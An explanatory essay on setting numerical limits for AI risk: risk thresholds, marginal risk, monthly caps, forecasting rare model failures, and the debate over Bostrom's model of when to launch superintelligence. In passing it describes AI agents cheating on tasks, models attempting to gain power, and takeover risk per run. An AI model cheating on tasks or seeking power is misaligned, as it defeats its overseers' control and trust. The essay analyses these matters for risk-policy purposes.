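Limits also vary between industries and countries. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people was 1 in a million per year for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, but 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI developer who wanted to copy another industry's limit could choose between numbers that differ by a factor of 100,000.

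### Risk thresholds for AI

Government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that no major regulatory framework for AI gives a number for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists deciding which risks to accept as an area with unsolved problems.

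In 2024, AI developers did not appear to have numerical limits either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company adds safety measures. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds", but they did not include a probability, let alone one per year or per model. Koessler and colleagues thought the companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was.

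A risk threshold, by contrast, is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A company can apply the same limit to different dangers. Without numbers, it might unknowingly accept a 1 in 100 chance of a disastrous cyberattack while refusing a 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally deadly biological attack. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

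The main drawback of risk limits is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They would let risk estimates inform, but not determine, decisions about releasing a model. This seems sensible as long as two careful assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

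Anyone who sets a risk threshold must choose a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. If terrorists needed two years to turn a model's advice into a weapon, a limit on harm within 12 months of release would not cover the attack.

One way to avoid this problem is to use several periods. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that AI evaluators with access to companies' code and research notes forecast the probability of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company deploys the model. Regulators would act on the forecasts. Suppose two models each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster in the first month. If the 12-month figure is 0.15 percent for one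 and 1.2 percent for the other, most of the first model's risk comes in the first month, while the second model's risk continues through the year.

The choice of period also affects which harms count as catastrophic. A model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people. The deaths can come from one event or from all of a developer's models over any 12 months. Fifty accidents within a year that killed two people each would qualify. Because the 12 months don't have to match a calendar year, 60 deaths in November and 60 more in February would also qualify. But deaths are counted separately for each developer, so if two developers' models killed 60 people each, neither developer would reach 100.

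A limit can also depend on benefits. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit to society justifies the risk of one death, using aviation as their guide and company revenue as the measure of benefit. This amounts to a limit on deaths per dollar of revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this approach would work well for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

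### Marginal risk

Criminals already carry out cyberattacks without AI, so blaming a new model for all of them would make little sense. For dangers like this, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit marginal risk, the increase in risk that the model causes. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

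Marginal risk depends on the baseline to which the new model is compared. The baseline could be a world without AI, the company's previous model or the best model any competitor offers. Changing the baseline can change the verdict, just as changing a denominator can.

Suppose the chance of a major attack is 2 percent a year without AI, and that each new model raises it by half a percentage point.

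| | Chance of attack per year | Increase over previous model | Relative increase | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 25% | 0.5 points |
| Second model | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 20% | 1.0 point |
| Third model | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 17% | 1.5 points |
| Tenth model | 7.0% | 0.5 points | 8% | 5.0 points |

If each model adds half a percentage point of risk, all ten models pass a limit of one point above the previous model, even though the total risk more than triples. The third model fails if the limit is one point above a world without AI. The relative increase is the most misleading of the three measures because it divides each half-point by a total that earlier models have raised, which makes each model look safer than the last.

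Including competitors' models in the baseline creates another problem. Suppose two companies each release a model that alone would raise the chance of an attack from 2 to 5 percent, and having both available is no worse than having one. Withdrawing either model would not reduce the risk, because attackers could use the other. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, although together the two models add three percentage points. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry that if companies include competitors' future models in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

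Marginal risk is still useful to a company deciding whether to release one model, because its decision changes only that risk. A government that can restrict every company should consider the total risk.

### Limits per release

In an online discussion about pausing AI development, one writer was willing to accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction for each new model in OpenAI's GPT series, in return for AI's benefits. Someone replied that this was "wild", because a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. The writer answered that AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics. It is uncertain whether AI would reduce them by enough, and the writer thought that AI progress was more likely to increase such risks at first.

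Another commenter argued that 800,000 was far too low because it left out disasters short of extinction. Assuming that AI disasters vary in size as wars do, the commenter calculated 67.6 million expected deaths per release. Smaller disasters should count, but this calculation assumes a minimum of 25.3 million deaths. That implies every new GPT would kill at least that many people, which does not follow from a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction.

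A limit per release doesn't restrict the number of releases. If the risks are independent, the probability of extinction after 400 releases is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^400 = 3.9 percent.

Reaching that total would take a century at four releases a year, or ten years at 40 a year spread across several companies. Four releases a year would add up to an annual risk of 0.04 percent, 40,000 times Russell's limit.

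A limit per release also works badly if most of the danger is state risk, which builds up while a model is in use. A company could keep one dangerous model running for ten years and have it count against the limit only once.

### One percent per company per month

The monthly cap proposed by the AI Futures Project avoids that loophole because it covers every month in which a company operates. The group proposes four options, and its best guess is that the cap is the ideal system, though it thinks the cap would take longer to prepare and could be hard to carry out well. The cap would rely on outside assessors' estimates, and the 1 percent figure is only an example.

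A company that stays exactly at the cap of 1 percent a month has an 11 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year (1 − 0.99^12), so the monthly figure makes the cap sound stricter than it is. The probability that at least one company causes a catastrophe grows quickly when several are at the cap. The table assumes that their risks are independent.

| Companies at the cap | Probability over 1 year | Probability over 30 months |
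|---|---|---|
| One | 11% | 26% |
| Three | 30% | 60% |
| Five | 45% | 78% |

The AI Futures Project's example has three leading companies. The total risk could be lower if their risks are not independent, perhaps because they all rely on the same flawed safety method. If the companies could only fail together, it would be 11 percent over a year.

Because the limit is per company, the total risk allowed depends on how many companies there are. A new competitor would add another allowance of 1 percent a month, and a merger would remove one. To limit the total, a government could set a single limit of 1 percent a month for the whole industry. Split among five companies, that would allow each about 0.2 percent a month.

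The monthly cap is also much looser than the forum writer's limit. A company would have to release about 1,200 models a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk, to reach the cap. The comparison is rough because people could survive some existential catastrophes.

A cap on monthly risk limits only the highest rate, so it may allow much more total risk than companies take. Gan studies a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe of 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, over a development period of at most 30 months. If the companies were at the ceiling throughout, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent. Under one policy that meets the ceiling, the probability is only 8 percent, because the monthly risk stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

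Gan suggests that a limit on the total hazard would control the probability of catastrophe directly. A limit of 0.1, for example, would keep that probability below 10 percent, whether companies used up the allowance in six months or six years.

It may also be impossible to meet both a strict cap and a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times over the cap without safety research, so researchers would have to halve its hazard nearly six times. If they used all of a lab's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months. The total of about 17 months is within the 30-month deadline. But if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

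Unlike an airline regulator, a government could not use accident records to check whether companies were obeying the cap. A company at exactly 1 percent a month would have an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, while a company ten times safer would have a 98.8 percent chance. A year without a catastrophe would therefore give the government very little help in telling the two apart, and enforcement would depend almost entirely on the assessors' judgment.

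### Failures per run

Smaller failures happen often enough to be counted. Suppose AI agent A cheats on its task in 1 percent of runs and agent B in 60 percent. A thousand runs of B would produce 600 cases of cheating. If people ran A 100 times as often, its 100,000 runs would produce 1,000 cases.

The reversal rule implies that A causes more total incidents than B once people use it more than 60 times as much. Someone with a fixed number of tasks should still prefer A, but a regulator with a limit on incidents per month might have to pay more attention to A.

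Rare failures are harder to measure because a test may be too small to include any. If a model handles 1,000 test queries without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. A rate of 0.3 percent would still mean 3 million failures in a billion queries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting failures that do not appear in a small test. The researchers estimate the probability that each query will lead to a failure, rather than recording only whether the model fails. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of the text, even if the model never gives that answer during the test.

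A larger set of queries usually includes a riskier one, and the highest failure probability rises in a regular way as the set grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of 1 in 10^12, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10^9. Making the set ten times larger has reduced the exponent by a quarter, from 12 to 9. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be about 6.8 for 10,000 queries, 5.1 for 100,000 and 3.8 for a million. The riskiest of a million queries would have a failure probability of about 1 in 6,000.

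Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including attempts to gain power and help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method relies on the test queries resembling the ones people send later. If someone finds a new way around a model's safeguards, the forecast could be much too low.

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for AI systems based on aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. A public authority would choose an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Testers would then make random changes to sample inputs and estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. The certificate would cover accidental errors but not deliberate attacks.

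The certificate's limit is per input, while the aviation limit is per hour. Suppose an automatic braking system checks ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If any misread image could cause a crash, the system would need a failure rate of about 1 in 36 trillion per image to meet a limit of one in a billion per hour. If one mistake rarely matters because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, a much higher failure rate per image could meet the same hourly limit.

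A similar disagreement arose in an online debate about superintelligent AI. One participant argued that such systems would need at least "13 9s" of safety, meaning no more than one failure in 10 trillion runs, because they would run trillions of times. Another replied that one or two nines might be enough, since nearly all of those runs would use too little computing power to lead to a takeover.

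The reply is right that harmless runs don't belong in the denominator, just as men don't belong in the denominator for ovarian cancer. But the number of nines needed depends on how many dangerous runs remain. If only one run in a billion could lead to a takeover, 10 trillion runs would include 10,000 dangerous ones. Keeping the expected number of takeovers to one would require a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per dangerous run, or four nines (99.99 percent reliability). Even then, the chance of at least one takeover would be 63 percent. With two nines, the expected number of takeovers would be 100.

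## AI catastrophe counted in deaths and in life expectancy

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about how much harm to expect, depending on whether they count only people alive today or future people too. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. If 10^16 people would otherwise live in the future, an estimate Häggström takes from Nick Bostrom, the expected loss is 10 billion lives.

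The same risk seems trivial when measured in life expectancy. Each person faces one micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which lowers the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by about 21 minutes.

These figures count only the life that AI might destroy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also counts the life that AI might add, which can turn the loss into a large gain.

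### Bostrom's comparison

Bostrom likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people would have an average of 40 years left, roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

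If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At a 90 percent risk, for example, launching would cause 7.2 billion expected deaths, but average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140.

### When to launch

Delay also gives researchers time to make AI safer, so Bostrom goes on to ask when to launch. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 the rate after a successful one, p0 the risk of catastrophe today and r the speed at which safety research reduces it. The life expectancy from launching after t years is

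E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1.

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the life expectancy afterwards.

This formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r). With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that threshold is 18.6 percent. The best wait is then 8 months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. Much faster research would shorten the 9.4-year wait to a year or two, because the risk would soon be low. If research removed only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, launching immediately would be best, because waiting would reduce the risk too slowly.

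The model overstates the harm of short delays. Its constant death rate of 1/40 a year implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 people actually die each day, which is only about 62 million a year, or 0.78 percent of the population. The model's rate is too high at first because real death rates rise with age.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent now and 18 percent in a year. An immediate launch would leave an expected 6.4 billion survivors. Launching a year later would leave the same number of today's people alive at the model's death rate, but 6.5 billion at the real rate of 0.78 percent. Putting the real rate into the formula gives a best wait of 11 years instead of 8 months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be several years.

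Bostrom's more elaborate models also let the speed of safety research vary over time. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

### Counting future generations

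Bostrom left future generations for a later paper, but his earlier work shows how much they can matter. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes a 2013 passage in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at over a hundred times a million lives. Multiplying 10^16 future lives by 10^(−8) gives 100 million lives. If those 10^16 lives were spread over a billion years, ten years would also be a hundred-millionth of the total. A reduction in risk of just over a millionth of a percentage point could therefore justify even a delay that made ten years worthless.

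That calculation leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch ends them. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if the launch happens when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.1 / (0.1 + 10.5), or about 0.9 percent. The fall from 20 percent takes 29 years.

The table compares three options, using Bostrom's assumptions about life expectancy and a constant population of 8 billion.

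| Numerator | Launch now | Launch in 29 years | Never launch | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from AI | 1.6 billion | 75 million | 0 | Never |
| Life expectancy of people now alive | 1,120 years | 690 years | 40 years | Now |
| Expected future lives lost, out of 10,000 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 380 trillion | Nearly all | In 29 years |

Each option is best by one of the measures. Never launching loses nearly all future lives because a constant 0.1 percent yearly risk would end humanity after about 1,000 years on average.

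Launching advanced AI looks more urgent for individuals than for humanity because individuals die much sooner than civilisations. Binder's earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish people should accept a higher one.

Even modest concern for future people considerably delays the best date to launch superintelligence. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated the effect if people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moves from 8 months away to 11 years away, and people still have a life expectancy of about 1,000 years.

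Oliver Habryka, another commenter, objected to leaving future people out. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately.

Häggström notes that when future people are counted, even a 1 in 10^30 chance of extinction can amount to trillions of expected deaths under larger estimates of the future population. Anyone who took such figures literally could hardly do everyday things such as crossing the street. He now considers it impractical to bring future generations into arguments about AI, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

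### How much depends on living for 1,400 years

Several commenters objected that the assumed life extension determines the answer. Bostrom conceded that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk of catastrophe is high. He pointed to his later models, some of which give less weight to years of life further in the future.

The table shows the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching, with and without a 3 percent annual discount.

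| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk, no discount | Highest risk, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 20% | 9% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 1 billion years | Almost 100% | 45% |

The commenters are right that the result depends heavily on whether superintelligence would stop ageing or add only a decade or two of life. With the discount, though, it makes almost no difference whether people would live for 1,400 years or a billion.

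Longer lives might also come without superintelligence. If other research could raise life expectancy to 1,000 years, the highest acceptable risk without a discount would fall from 97 to 29 percent. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, for example, it might make sense to wait 50 years. One commenter complained that Bostrom models the speed of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such progress in longevity is. Bostrom answered that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

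In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion. They ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for faster economic growth. A planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk, and might give up transformative AI if the risk could not be eliminated. Accepting the risk becomes worthwhile only if the benefit of extra consumption can grow without limit.

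Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years have diminishing value, which lengthens the best waiting times only moderately. His results probably differ from Growiec and Prettner's partly because their planner gains wealth, while the people in his model gain centuries of healthy life.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Average life expectancy can rise even if most people are worse off. Suppose only a tenth of the population would get the new medicine, and launching the AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Counting that risk, the people who get the medicine would have a life expectancy of 700 years, while everyone else's would fall from 40 years to 20. The average would still more than double, from 40 to 88.

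The best wait before launch also depends on age. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about 4 months for someone with 10 years left to live and 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The view that a life is complete at about 70 favours a later launch, because an early one could stop young people from reaching that age. Bostrom rejects this view for a world in which old people would be healthy.

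Another commenter used one of Bostrom's footnotes to make the 97 percent figure look monstrous. In the footnote, x can stand for the expected fraction of people who die, so in the first model a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people. The surviving 3 percent would live for 1,400 years, an average of 42 years across the whole population, slightly more than the original 40. Few people would approve of that exchange, and anyone who cares about future generations would find the gamble even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

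Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people selected by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. The defence is reasonable, but it means that life expectancy isn't enough to decide whether to launch.

### Consent

Häggström mainly objects that nobody has asked the people at risk. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. He contrasts this driver, who at least asks the passengers, with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked few, if any, of the 8 billion people it might endanger.

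People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his limit at a 2 percent chance of extinction, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström's limit is well below the current risk, which he puts at over 10 percent. He also warns that a limit like Aaronson's would allow far more total risk if it applied to each new model separately.

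Informed consent, as used in medical ethics, is of limited help with projects that affect everyone. If every person on Earth had a veto, no such project could go ahead, but without a veto, people cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

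Jan Kulveit similarly objected in the online discussion that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Kulveit compared this to letting a social planner schedule a patient's surgery without considering the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision, regardless of who should make it.

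This answers Kulveit's complaint about who decides, but the surgery analogy has a deeper problem because a patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, while a launch would also endanger everyone who refused.

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Kulveit expected people to use the paper as a general argument for speeding up anyway. Clark (2026) summarised the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

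One reply to the demand for consent is that people who would die during a delay have not agreed to the delay either. A commenter compared a government that holds back medical progress by pausing AI to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. Another answered that delaying a cure withholds a benefit rather than causing a death. That distinction is a reason to focus on expected deaths from AI, and anyone who rejects it has a reason to also count the deaths that AI would prevent.
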